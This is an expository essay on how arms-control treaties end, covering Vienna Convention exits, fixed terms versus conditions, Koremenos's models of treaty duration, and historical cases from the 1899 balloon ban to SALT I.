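# Time limits in arms-control treaties and uncertain technological risk

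## How arms-control treaties end

An arms-control treaty is an agreement between states to limit, reduce or ban some kind of weapon. Most such treaties specify how long their restrictions last, and the length varies considerably. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither government had withdrawn, but the treaty had reached the end of its ten-year term and the one five-year extension its text allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban in force since 1997, has "unlimited duration" under its closing provisions, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*.

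Nothing has replaced New START. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

An agreement's *ending rule* sets when and how its restrictions stop or relax. A *sunset clause* is an ending rule that stops a restriction on a stated date unless the parties act. A date is easy to write into a treaty, but it can come too early or too late because the danger the treaty addresses may grow or shrink faster or slower than expected, especially when it depends on a technology whose progress nobody can forecast.

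### The legal exits

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the general law on how treaties end. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 54 covers the ordinary cases (official British text, UK foreign ministry [FCDO], 1980). A treaty can end, or a party can leave, in whatever way the treaty provides, and the parties can end it at any time if they all agree.

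Expiry and withdrawal are both endings that the treaty itself provides for. *Expiry* occurs when the treaty's term runs out, as New START's did. It applies to all parties at once, and none has to give a reason. *Withdrawal* is a decision by one party, which normally has to give notice. Withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it, much as expiry would, but in a treaty with more parties, those that remain are still bound by all their obligations to each other.

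Parties can also end a treaty by concluding a new one on the same subject, if they mean the new one to govern or the two cannot operate side by side (Article 59). Article XIV of New START, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, expressly terminated the 2002 Moscow Treaty on the day New START took effect. Before that day, New Paradigms Forum's *“New START” Eliminates Arms Limits For Seven Years* pointed out that the Moscow Treaty's limits would otherwise have run to the end of 2012, while the two sides would have seven years to meet the new ones.

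Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for termination or withdrawal, unless the evidence shows that the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A party that has such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. Arms-control treaties seldom omit a withdrawal clause, and the notice periods they set tend to be shorter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

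Article 60 covers *material breach*, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other side may then terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With more parties, termination requires the unanimous agreement of everyone except the violator, though a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A further provision, which fits disarmament closely, lets any party suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A state's position changes in roughly this way if it gave up its chemical weapons on the understanding that its neighbours had none, and a neighbour turns out to have kept some.

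A fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, seems the most promising ground for leaving a treaty about technology, but it is very narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A party cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Governments that sign an agreement about a fast-moving technology will have trouble arguing later that they did not foresee the technology changing. Article 62 also cannot extend a treaty that expires while the danger is still growing, because an extension requires the parties' agreement.

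A party that relies on breach or changed circumstances must also notify the others of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object (Article 65).

*Suspension* differs from expiry and withdrawal because the treaty continues to exist. During a suspension, the parties need not perform their obligations to each other, but they must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's resumption (Article 72). Termination imposes no such duty and frees the parties from further performance, leaving intact only the rights and legal situations that the treaty had already produced (Article 70).

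States argue about whether a suspension is lawful. When Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the United States called this a violation because the treaty has no provision for suspension, while Russia appealed to the Vienna Convention (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2025). Article 60 of the Convention allows suspension in response to a material breach even if the treaty does not mention suspension, so the real dispute is over whether Russia could justify its suspension by such a breach or on some other ground in the Convention.

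### Seven ending rules

Most of this law is a fallback for cases the drafters did not provide for. Drafters usually specify how a treaty ends, using one of seven rules or a mixture. The quickest way to tell the rules apart is to ask what happens if nobody does anything.

| Ending rule | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972), a five-year cap on US and Soviet missile launchers | The restrictions lapse |
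| Fixed date with optional extension | New START (2010), ten years plus at most five | The restrictions lapse |
| Extension conference | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), whose parties had to meet after 25 years and decide how long it would continue | The text gives no answer: the conference has to decide |
| Periodic review | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), with a review about every five years | The restrictions continue |
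| Verified condition | UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991), which kept a ban on Iraqi exports until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed as required | The restrictions continue |
| Date combined with a condition | Iran nuclear deal (2015), with a "Transition Day" for ending further sanctions after eight years, or sooner if inspectors reached a favourable conclusion | The date takes effect |
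| Unlimited duration with a withdrawal clause | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The restrictions continue |

(Resolution 687 is not a treaty. The Security Council imposed it on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but it is the plainest case of a restriction with a condition and no date.)

At a *review conference*, the parties examine how a treaty is working, and the treaty continues whatever they conclude. An *extension conference* must decide whether the treaty continues and for how long. A *verification milestone* is a condition that a named body must confirm before a restriction lifts. A *backstop date* is when the restriction lifts even if nobody has met or certified the condition. In the Iran deal, the backstop for Transition Day was the eight-year mark, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring it forward by concluding that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

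The default determines who has to persuade whom. When a restriction ends on a fixed date, the government that wants to keep it has to persuade the others to extend it, and in a two-party treaty the restriction lapses if either party refuses or neglects to act. When a restriction ends only after a condition is verified, the government that wants relief has to do the persuading. Iraq, for example, needed the agreement of the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members could block.

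### Why unlimited duration is not permanence

Nearly every arms-control treaty has a *withdrawal clause*, which lets a party leave after giving notice. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms-control agreements, finds nearly the same wording in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START. Each allows a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". The departing state has to describe the events, but no court or commission has to agree with its decision.

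Governments have used the withdrawal clause for different reasons. North Korea invoked it in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States invoked it in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow. The American notice cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups since 1972, and did not accuse Russia of anything. This is about as close as any withdrawal on record has come to being over technological change, and it was possible under a treaty with no end date. Russia tried to establish similar grounds in advance for leaving New START, declaring that a large enough build-up of American missile defences would count as an extraordinary event. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, replied that such one-sided statements did not alter anyone's legal obligations.

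The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the fullest example of an unlimited treaty that ended. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries eliminated 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. In the Reagan Library's text (1987), the first paragraph of Article XV made the treaty's duration unlimited, and the second allowed withdrawal on six months' notice.

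President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He cited a Russian cruise missile that violated the treaty, and he argued that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which had never been a party. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply (Congressional Research Service, 2019). When that deadline passed on 2 February 2019, the United States used two of the legal exits together, suspending its obligations immediately in response to the breach and giving formal notice of withdrawal.

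Russia denied the violation and suspended its own obligations two days later. The American Society of International Law quotes Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's accusation that the United States had itself been violating the treaty since 1999 by testing armed drones that resembled the banned cruise missiles.

A state can revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect (Article 68 of the Vienna Convention), so the two sides could have used the six-month notice period for a last round of bargaining. The Arms Control Association judges that neither side had made a serious effort to save the treaty since Trump's October announcement. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, on the timetable in Article XV (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, 2019). The Russian Foreign Ministry said the same day that the treaty had "ceased to have effect" (The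 Pioneer, *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States*, 2019). Both sides were now free to replace the missiles they had destroyed. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, covers events up to Oreshnik, a Russian intermediate-range missile now in Belarus.

The INF Treaty, which had unlimited duration, lasted 31 years, about twice as long as New START, which had a fixed term. The ending rule may not explain the difference. *The Irreversibility Paradox* attributes the INF Treaty's end more to a changed political landscape and Russian nuclear ambitions than to any fault in the drafting. In an interview for that study, the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig said that agreements to stop producing plutonium lasted because neither side needed any more of it. On this view, an "unlimited" restriction lasts as long as every party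 essential to it prefers to stay.

### Time and the risk variable

The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspection rights lasted 13 years and expired in 2001. Article XI let each side visit the other's missile bases and support facilities 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and ten times a year for the last five, or 185 times in all. Each side could also continuously monitor the gates of one missile plant in the other country for the same 13 years.

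An inspection quota that shrinks on a fixed schedule is in effect a forecast that leftover or hidden missiles will become less of a worry each year. For the old missiles, that forecast was probably right. But by 2008, according to the United States, Russia had begun testing missiles that violated the ban. The worry had begun to grow again, and the inspection schedule could not be adjusted in response. Inspectors might well have missed the new missiles anyway, since most of their visits were to sites connected with the old ones.

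The *risk variable* of a restriction is the quantity it is meant to control. For the INF Treaty, this was the number of banned missiles that each side had or could soon have. For the Iran deal, it was largely *breakout time*, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon once it decided to. An end date doesn't measure the risk variable but can stand in for it, as a use-by date stands in for a test of the milk. The date can be too early or too late. A *premature lapse* occurs when a restriction ends while the risk that justified it remains. A *surplus restriction* is one that continues after that risk has gone, so it burdens the parties without protecting anyone.

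Elapsed time is sometimes a good substitute for the risk variable. The INF Treaty gave the two sides three years to destroy their missiles, and this deadline was suitable because they knew how many missiles there were and controlled the pace of the work. Nobody had that knowledge or control over the missiles that Russia or China might want to build twenty years later. When is elapsed time a good measure of risk, and how inaccurate can it be when it is not?

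## Why states agree to a fixed term

Much of the theory on treaty length starts from a government that would refuse a permanent arms limit because it cannot tell how the agreement will turn out. Such a government may join only if the agreement has an end date. On this view, the end date is a form of insurance, because any losses from a bad agreement stop when the term ends.

A withdrawal clause is also insurance. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, treats duration limits and withdrawal clauses as parts of one toolkit and notes a drawback of making them too generous. If leaving is easy, states will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to spend money on complying. An end date is easier to use than a withdrawal clause because a state that lets a term run out need not act alone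 or give its reasons.

### Learning who gains

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos formally models a fixed term as insurance. In her model, states know that cooperation is worthwhile but can learn how the gains will be divided only by trying it. The agreement is therefore like what economists call an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, which people can judge only by trying it.

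The reading notes *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011) list the article's assumptions. The two states care about the future and dislike risk. They start with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way when new evidence arrives. They don't write a clause for every contingency because that would be too burdensome. Renegotiating and breaking a promise both have drawbacks.

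The simplest version of the model has two periods. The states first bargain over the division they expect. If their demands match, they choose between one agreement that covers both periods and two one-period agreements with renegotiation in between; otherwise there is no agreement. At the end of the first period they look at the results. States with the long agreement must then keep to its terms or renege and face the consequences. States with the short one adjust the terms to restore the division they had bargained for.

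However, results also depend on factors other than the agreement's terms, which Koremenos calls *noise*. If two countries agree on coffee quotas and one earns less than it expected in the first year, the cause may be an unfair quota or a frost.

A simplified version, with algebra that is not Koremenos's own, shows how these parts fit together. Each state expects to gain 100 a year. In fact one will gain 100 + x and the other 100 − x, where x is unknown, is as likely to be positive as negative, and has variance A. Each year's results also contain noise with variance N. (Both follow the usual bell curve.) After one year, the states' best estimate of x is the shift they observed multiplied by A/(A + N), so the noisier the results, the less they trust them. If they adjust the terms by that estimate, they remove this much variance from the second year:

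V = A² / (A + N)

If the states lose 1 for each unit of variance and 30 by renegotiating, a short agreement is worth having when V is more than 30. The "typical size" in the table is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Typical size of x | Typical size of noise | V | Is renegotiation worth 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
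| 20 | 20 | 200 | Yes |

The 2001 model predicts that a limited term with renegotiation becomes more attractive as uncertainty about who gains increases. It becomes less attractive with more noise, because reopening a bargain isn't worth the trouble if the parties have learned nothing about it.

Koremenos then extends the model to an unlimited future, in which states can choose a permanent agreement or a trial term followed by a permanent one. The length of the trial now matters, because states learn more from a longer trial but live with the wrong terms for longer. In the simplified version, if x and the noise both have a typical size of 10 and each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before, the best trial lasts three years. If the noise rises to 30, the best trial lasts six years and is worth less than half as much. Koremenos's case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,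 which had a first term of 25 years.

### When learning ends the agreement

In this model, learning helps cooperation because the parties use what they learn to revise the terms. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic result by not allowing revision. Its agreement also favours one party, and nobody knows which, but the parties can only stay or quit, and the agreement ends if either quits.

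Suppose the two parties are alike, and each can get a safe payoff of 1 a year outside the agreement. Inside it, the favoured party gets an average of 4 a year, in occasional lumps, and the other gets nothing. Each party will stay as long as it thinks it has at least a 25 percent chance of being the favoured one. The first lump shows which party is favoured, and the other leaves. The parties then get a combined 2 a year outside the agreement, instead of an average of 4 a year inside it.

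On average, the agreement lasts as long as the first lump of information takes to arrive, whether that is two years or ten, provided the lumps are still worth waiting for. Slow learning can therefore be better for everyone taken together if people outside the agreement benefit while it is in force. Bowen and colleagues have in mind the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, a court of last resort for trade disputes. The United States learned over the years that the court tended to rule against US protective tariffs, and in 2019 it disabled the court.

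Whether learning helps or hurts therefore depends largely on whether the winner can compensate the loser. In the example, the favoured party could give the other slightly more than 1 a year to stay, and both would be better off than outside the agreement. Trade negotiators can usually offer some form of compensation. It is harder to see what a state could offer a rival that has just discovered that a weapons limit leaves it exposed, though a looser limit on some other weapon might be enough.

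### Shocks, caution and cost

In the 2001 model, uncertainty exists at the start and goes away as the parties learn, but many surprises come later. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) considered events after signature that the parties neither foresee nor control, and derived three predictions. States should use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater, more when they are more risk-averse, and less when finite terms are more burdensome.

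Another piece of simplified algebra shows why, and again it is not taken from her article. Suppose the fair terms of an agreement drift at random, so that the variance between the written terms and the fair ones grows by q every year. Renegotiation resets the variance to zero and costs c. If r is the price the states put on a unit of variance, a term of T years costs them rqT/2 + c/T a year on average, and the cheapest term is:

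T = √(2c / rq)

With c = 50 and both r and q equal to 1, the best term is ten years. If q rises to 4, the best term falls to five years. Where renegotiation is very costly or the drift is very small, the best term is so long that the states could leave out the expiry date with little loss.

The cost c can include a long gap in inspections as well as diplomats' time. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, expired in December 2009 before its successor took effect. For more than a year afterwards, the United States could not inspect Russian nuclear forces on site, as Koremenos recalls in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book.

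### The sample and the results

Koremenos tested these ideas on agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where member states must register their treaties. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes the method. From the more than 50,000 agreements in the online series, she listed those under headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, put each list into random order, and checked the agreements one by one. She left out those with fewer than two states as parties, those too vague for anyone to judge compliance even in principle, and those that only arranged other negotiations or carried out other agreements. She counted an extended agreement once but a renegotiated one as new.

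One group of coders then answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement, including its duration. At least two people with nine months of training coded each text, and they disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions on average. A separate group, working with Koremenos, judged what problems the parties had been trying to solve. This separation matters because a coder who knew that an agreement had an end date might be tempted to conclude that the parties had faced uncertainty.

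Judging uncertainty is the most subjective part of the coding. An agreement counted as uncertain if shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. The coders inferred this from the agreement's subject and the history of the states involved. A 1973 investment convention between France and Mauritius qualified because Mauritius depended on sugar, had ethnic divisions and a fast-growing population, and might later want to nationalise foreign property.

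The sample grew from 145 agreements in the 2009 paper to 234 in the 2016 book. The typical agreement in the larger sample has a finite term. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements set an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Coders had marked similar shares of the smaller sample as uncertain (80 percent of economic agreements and 48 percent of environmental ones). This similarity is weak evidence by itself. The 2005 test is better evidence because it compared individual agreements and also measured how averse to risk the states were. Koremenos reports that all three predictions held up strongly.

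Coders marked 68 percent of the security agreements as uncertain, so on her theory states should set end dates in them more often than in environmental agreements and less often than in economic ones. But the figure comes from only 25 agreements, and the category is broad. Many of the agreements carry out a 1951 American military aid law. More than half of the security agreements in a related sample of 142 treaties have no withdrawal clause, according to a study that Helfer cites, whereas nearly every arms-control treaty has one. These averages may therefore be a poor guide to how negotiators choose the length of a weapons limit.

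### What the sample leaves out

The sample contains only agreements that entered into force. This is a problem for the boldest claim in the 2016 book, that when uncertainty is high a finite term is a necessary condition for an agreement to exist at all. The best evidence for that would be negotiations that failed because somebody insisted on permanence, and such negotiations leave nothing in a treaty series. (Koremenos devotes an appendix to the question.)

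Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studies about 43 arms-control negotiations since 1945, including failures. She finds that limiting an agreement's scope and duration makes it quicker and easier to reach but less durable. Her example is SALT I, the talks that produced a five-year cap on missile launchers in 1972. The agreement's modest scope and length made it possible under great uncertainty, but it didn't last because its benefits were short-lived. She argues that a wide range of terms, including measures that let each side see what the other is doing, helps a treaty last longer. Her example of a durable treaty is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but Russia finished leaving it in 2023.

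A fixed term may also make an agreement faster to negotiate. In a random sample of agreements across several issue areas, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. It tests the explanation that negotiators fight harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely. States may also prefer indefinite agreements for subjects that are slow to negotiate anyway, which would account for part of the difference.

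Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam raised a different objection to Koremenos, who explains an agreement's duration by the problem it addresses and the states that sign it. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that many states already have agreements with each other on the same subject, and that these affect the design of the next one. Two governments may have learned enough about each other from past dealings not to need a short trial. Past dealings may also make renewal so routine that a short term is almost no burden.

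Koremenos's material includes four food-aid agreements that the United States and Taiwan concluded between 1957 and 1967, each with its own list of goods. Her counting rules treat renegotiated agreements as separate observations, but a negotiator working on the fourth had three earlier texts to copy from. If all four set an end date, that may be one decision copied three times. *(Re)discovering the continent* maintains that her agreements mostly arise independently, but it does so to contrast them with the institutions of the European Union, where new members have to adopt existing models. Agreements can be more independent than that and still borrow terms from one another. Uncertainty can still matter a great deal if negotiators copy earlier terms, but some of its measured effect may be due to habit.

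Earlier arms-control agreements clearly influence later ones. New START replaced one treaty and followed another, and its negotiators could draw on decades of inspection practice. The first agreement on a new technology would have no such history, so Koremenos's position probably describes that case better than the other position does.

### Can an end date make a promise firmer?

People usually assume that a state shows it is serious by binding itself for as long as possible. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, relied on a similar assumption when he compared two kinds of American agreement, treaties approved by the Senate and executive agreements. He found that treaties stayed longer on the official list of agreements in force and concluded that they signal a deeper commitment.

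Koremenos (2019) replies in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the study she is answering counted completed agreements as failures. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that include the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to face high uncertainty and to have an end date. On her reading, executive agreements end sooner because the states that made them intended them to.

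Her more interesting claim is that an end date can make a promise believable. No court can enforce a promise between governments, so the promise is credible only while keeping it suits each of them. If a treaty's terms may become intolerable to a government in eight years, its partners will expect it to break a permanent promise at about that point, but they can believe a promise to obey the terms for five years.

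The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is her main example. It set a quota for each exporting country in order to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to grow further. They could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but they could accept temporary ones and renegotiate them later. The quotas were revised in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. Cooperation continued through this series of short agreements for about a quarter of a century.

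The United States, a coffee importer, probably would not have joined an indefinite cartel. It disliked managed markets and took part to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War. By the time it lost interest, Koremenos writes, prices had steadied and the exporters' economies had diversified, so the cartel had served its purpose. She also compares the coffee agreements with the racial discrimination convention of 1965, which has no end date but arguably required less change in what governments did.

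This is a good answer to Nyarko, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. A series of short agreements amounts to a lasting commitment only if the parties keep renewing them, and nothing in the first agreement requires them to. A treaty that lapses because its problem has gone away looks the same on an official list as one that lapses because a party saw an advantage in letting it lapse. To tell success from premature lapse, someone has to check the risk variable on the day the treaty ends.

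### When the unknown is a technology

Several assumptions in these models readily apply to a treaty on a fast-moving and dangerous technology. Its parties could not write a clause for every possible discovery, renegotiation would take considerable time and effort, and governments would care about what happened after the first term. Koremenos lists scientific and technical uncertainty among the kinds that favour a finite term.

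The insurance a fixed term provides covers what states pay to comply. One agreement in her sample is a 1974 treaty between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them. Coders marked it as uncertain partly because nobody knew how much pollution the water could take before the damage became permanent. This is much like the question of how far a dangerous technology can go before it is too late to stop it. But the coders said they counted this uncertainty because the answer would change what each country had to pay to comply. An end date protects Denmark and Sweden from paying too much, but it does not protect the strait.

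Risk aversion can work against a fixed term. In the models, a cautious government wants an end date because it fears being stuck with a bad bargain. But a government that fears the weapon more than a bad bargain will want the restriction to continue until it is fairly sure the danger has passed. In the models, the parties can also correct a mistake at the next renegotiation, which is true of a coffee quota but may not be true of a weapon.

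Learning is also harder. Coffee exporters got new figures on prices and sales every year, but states that comply with a ban on a technology see much the same world whether or not the technology was ever dangerous. They have to learn mostly from research outside the agreement, and the ban may forbid some of that research. In the 2001 model, this is a very noisy environment, which favours a long first term or a permanent agreement. But rapid technical progress means large shocks, which favour short terms in the 2005 model. The theory therefore gives no single answer for a technology that advances quickly and is hard to learn about.

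The parties are also unlikely to start with the same beliefs, which the 2001 model requires. If two governments use the formula for the best term and disagree only about the speed of change, the one that puts q at 1 will ask for ten years and the one that puts it at 4 will ask for five. For a new technology, there may be no defensible way to put a number on q. Nelson makes a related distinction between risk and uncertainty, and argues that methods suited to risk produce arms-control agreements that don't last.

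The assumption in the 2001 model least likely to hold is that the parties' relative bargaining power stays the same, so that renegotiation reflects only what they have learned. If they all learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, they can agree to extend the limits, and the expiry date will have done little harm. But a technology may also put one party ahead of the others during the term. The coffee agreements survived a shift of this kind, but Brazil had to accept only a smaller share of a market. A state with a new military lead would have to give up some or all of it, and under a fixed-term treaty it could keep the lead by declining to renew.

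## Expiry on a fixed date, from the balloon ban to New START

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned armies from dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. This was one of the first arms-control agreements with an end date, and it had one because some delegates expected the technology to improve. Later fixed-term treaties limited battleships and then nuclear missiles, but their negotiators mostly chose the dates for other reasons.

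### The balloon ban

Russia's circular note of 30 December 1898 proposed a ban on discharging projectiles or explosives "from balloons or by similar means". Armies had used balloons only on a small scale until then, but people were already speculating about aircraft in future wars, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The final text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in *Declaration (IV,1)*, also covers "other new methods of a similar nature". This wording was broad enough to include aeroplanes, which the Wright brothers first flew four years later. The ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it stopped applying as soon as a state that had not accepted it joined the war.

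A subcommittee first approved a ban with no time limit. William Crozier, an American army captain, then persuaded the delegates to limit it to five years. He argued that it made sense to ban the balloons of 1899, which could not be steered and carried very little, so their bombs would fall by chance on soldiers and civilians alike. But he said nobody had any experience of the weapon they were proposing to ban forever. Someone might invent an aircraft that could strike the decisive point of a battlefield, which would shorten the fighting and spare people elsewhere. If that didn't happen, the delegates could extend the ban.

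Crozier wanted an end date so that the ban would not outlast the need for it. The risk he had in mind was inaccurate bombing, which he expected to decrease as aircraft improved. He did not address the possibility that better aircraft would also carry far more bombs to far more places. He also assumed that a conference would meet at the right time to extend the ban.

Aircraft improved considerably before the diplomats met again. Ferdinand von Zeppelin's first steerable airship flew in July 1900, two months before the declaration entered into force. The declaration's five-year term ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. A month later, Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles without landing. A second peace conference might have renewed the ban in time, but the Russo-Japanese War delayed the conference until 1907. The ban therefore lapsed without any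 government having to decide to end it, just as powered flight was becoming practical.

The 1907 conference replaced the five-year term with "a period extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference", in the words of *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915). Delegates expected the third conference in about 1915, after the same interval as between the first two. The First World War prevented that conference from ever being held, so the renewed ban has never expired. It took effect on 27 November 1909, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* still lists it as in force.

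The declaration has survived legally but has had very little practical effect. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had accepted the original but did not sign the 1907 version. Britain signed in 1907 after refusing in 1899. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and the major air powers of the First World War were free to bomb because several of them were outside the declaration.

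Technology probably influenced this outcome more than any other in this section. Several governments were willing to give up bombing from the air when balloons were nearly useless for it, but not once they could see a use for aircraft. The 1907 conference also gave them another reason not to sign, because it extended the permanent rule against bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air. A government could tell itself that this rule dealt with the worst of the danger and left it free to bomb armies.

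### Battleships until 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five countries. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Under Article XXIII, the treaty was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. A party could end it on that date by giving notice at least two years earlier. If nobody did, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. In either case, one party's notice would end the treaty for all five.

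The treaty gives no reason for choosing 1936, but the date fits its building schedule. With a few exceptions, the parties stopped laying down battleships for ten years, and afterwards could replace each ship as it turned 20. If the treaty had ended with the ten-year pause, its limits would have expired just as battleship construction resumed.

Article XXI allowed a party to ask for a conference if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. It also required the United States to arrange a review conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider changes in view of "possible technical and scientific developments".

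The eight years were due to end in August 1931, but the parties met in London in 1930 because cruisers had become a more pressing problem. The Washington treaty had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many a navy could have, and navies responded by building large cruisers up to those limits. In London, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five countries extended the pause in battleship building through 1936.

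The bigger technical change was in naval aviation. Aircraft carriers were experimental in 1922. The Washington treaty limited their total tonnage but let navies convert some unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them, which is how the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* began. In December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft crippled an American battle fleet in harbour, and land-based Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships at sea. By then, five years after the treaty ended, battleship tonnage had become a poor measure of naval power, though it had been a reasonable one when the treaty was signed.

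Japan, not aircraft, ended the treaty. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its navy objected to being allowed three tons for every five allowed to the American and British navies, and wanted the same upper limit for everyone. By then Japan had also seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. It left the next naval conference in January 1936 when the others refused to accept an equal limit.

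The treaty ended for political reasons, because Japan objected to the ratio. Article XXI offered a way to revise the limits in response to new technology, but that was not Japan's complaint. The notice period had some value because it gave the other governments two years to prepare for the end of the limits and negotiate a replacement.

### Limits that loosen when others build

Britain, France and the United States signed that replacement, the Second London Naval Treaty, in March 1936. Without Japan, they gave up on capping total tonnage. They kept limits on the size and guns of individual ships, agreed to tell one another what they were building, and set the treaty to expire on 31 December 1942.

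They also wrote two clauses for the possibility that others would build larger ships. The new treaty lowered the maximum gun calibre for battleships from 16 inches to 14, but under the first clause the limit would return to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused it that March, and the United States then gave its new *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its *King George V* class and kept them rather than delay the ships.

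The second clause let a party depart from the treaty's limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that exceeded them. That party had to notify and consult the others to keep any departure as small as possible. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was not building battleships over 35,000 tons. Japan declined, and in June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

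They were right to be suspicious, but their new limit was much too low to match what Japan was building. The previous November, Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which was designed to carry 18.1-inch guns and displace over 60,000 tons. They had applied the clause using the best information available, but Japan had kept the real figures secret.

Unlike a fixed expiry date, these clauses tied the limits to what other countries did. They let Britain, France and the United States respond to Japan without abandoning the treaty. But neither clause provided for tighter limits if Japan changed its mind. The treaty also never reached its end date. When war broke out in September 1939, more than three years before that date, Britain invoked a clause that let it suspend its obligations.

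### Five years for missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed limits on long-range nuclear missiles in two agreements of May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which covered defences, had unlimited duration with a review every five years. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which covered offensive missiles, was to last five years unless the two sides replaced it sooner with a more complete agreement.

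The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building, which left the United States with 1,710 and the Soviet Union with over 2,300. American negotiators could accept the difference partly because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in technology, and partly because the agreement was temporary. Many senators still disliked it, and when Congress approved the agreement, it asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

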